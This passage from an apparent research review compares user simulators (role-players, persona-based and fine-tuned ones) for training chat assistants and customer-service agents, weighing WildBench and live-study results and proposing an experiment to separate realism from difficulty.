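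Participants preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Both 95% confidence intervals lie above 50%. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to real users.

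Another comparison of the assistants used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, and language models checked each reply against a list of requirements. It included two improved role-players, one that started with a real user's first message and one with varied personas. The table shows how often each trained assistant met more requirements than the untrained one. It also shows the untrained assistant's score with each simulator, where a lower score means a more difficult user.

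| Simulator used in training | Untrained assistant's score with it | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 63.3 | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 60.9 | 68.4% |

The simulators rank in the same order in both columns. The most realistic one is also the most difficult, so the assistant trained with it may have done better because its training was harder. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned simulator exposed the assistant to a broader range of behavior, which would fit the case for variety as well as realism.

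One comparison favors realism. The role-player with personas was only 2.2 points easier than the fine-tuned simulator, yet the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.5% of direct comparisons against the one trained with the role-player. Using a larger model also made the fine-tuned simulator more useful but didn't significantly help the role-player. But the scores are a rough measure of difficulty, because the judges may react to the users' style as well as the quality of the assistant's replies.

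These results may also not carry over to the returns desk. On WildBench, the advantage over training with the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in math or coding. The researchers suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on how well the assistant solves problems than on how it deals with the user. A return has a correct outcome, but the agent still has to get the facts from the customer.

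### The live study of Persona Policies

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested agents on customer-service tasks, so its live study is closer to the returns desk. The study compares an agent fine-tuned only on conversations with the default simulator to one fine-tuned partly on conversations with evolved personas. On retail tasks with the default simulator, the second agent succeeded 75.0% of the time and the first 67.5%, so practice with difficult customers didn't make the second agent worse with easy ones.

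Then 36 people had 239 chats with the two agents, 116 with the first and 123 with the second, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Default simulator only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant considered the task complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

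The second agent's task success rate was 6.9 percentage points higher than the first agent's 29.5%, which the paper's summary gives as a 23% gain. If the chats are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about 19. The paper also compares the agents within each task and finds the odds of success about twice as high with the second agent, whereas the overall percentages imply odds only 1.4 times as high. All the measures of quality favor the second agent, but the study is too small to establish how much that agent helped real customers or to rule out chance as the reason for its higher success rate.

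The way participants received instructions may also have favored it. After each of the agent's messages, a panel could show two suggested ways to continue, one cooperative and one resistant. Participants wrote their own replies and didn't have to follow either suggestion. But the panel showed order numbers and other identifiers only when the agent asked for them, so participants couldn't list everything in their first message. The evolved personas also tend to withhold identifiers and resist requests, so participants may have behaved more like them than ordinary customers would.

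### Realism at equal difficulty

Neither study varies realism while keeping difficulty equal. The fine-tuned simulator was harder than the role-players. Persona Policies matched the amount of training data, but not how often the agent failed with the two kinds of customer. Bao and colleagues changed only how much of the user's message reached the agent, so their results show the effect of added difficulty, not of realism.

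To separate the two, a developer could build a realistic and an unrealistic simulator with which the untrained agent fails equally often, train a copy of the agent with each, and test both copies with people. The developer would also have to match how difficulty is spread across the simulated customers, and adjust that spread as the two agents improve, because it affects how much each agent can learn. Suppose the agent fails in 36% of conversations. If every customer has a 36% chance of defeating it, most groups of eight conversations with one customer contain both successes and failures, so the agent can learn from them through GRPO. If 36% of customers always defeat it and the rest never do, all the conversations in a group end the same way and the agent learns nothing.

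The test would also need far more conversations than the live study of Persona Policies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 37%, a developer would need about 700 independent chats with each agent. It would help to include two unrealistic simulators, one with widely varied behavior and one with little variety. If the agent trained with the varied simulator did as well with people as the agent trained with realistic users, developers could put less effort into making difficult users realistic.
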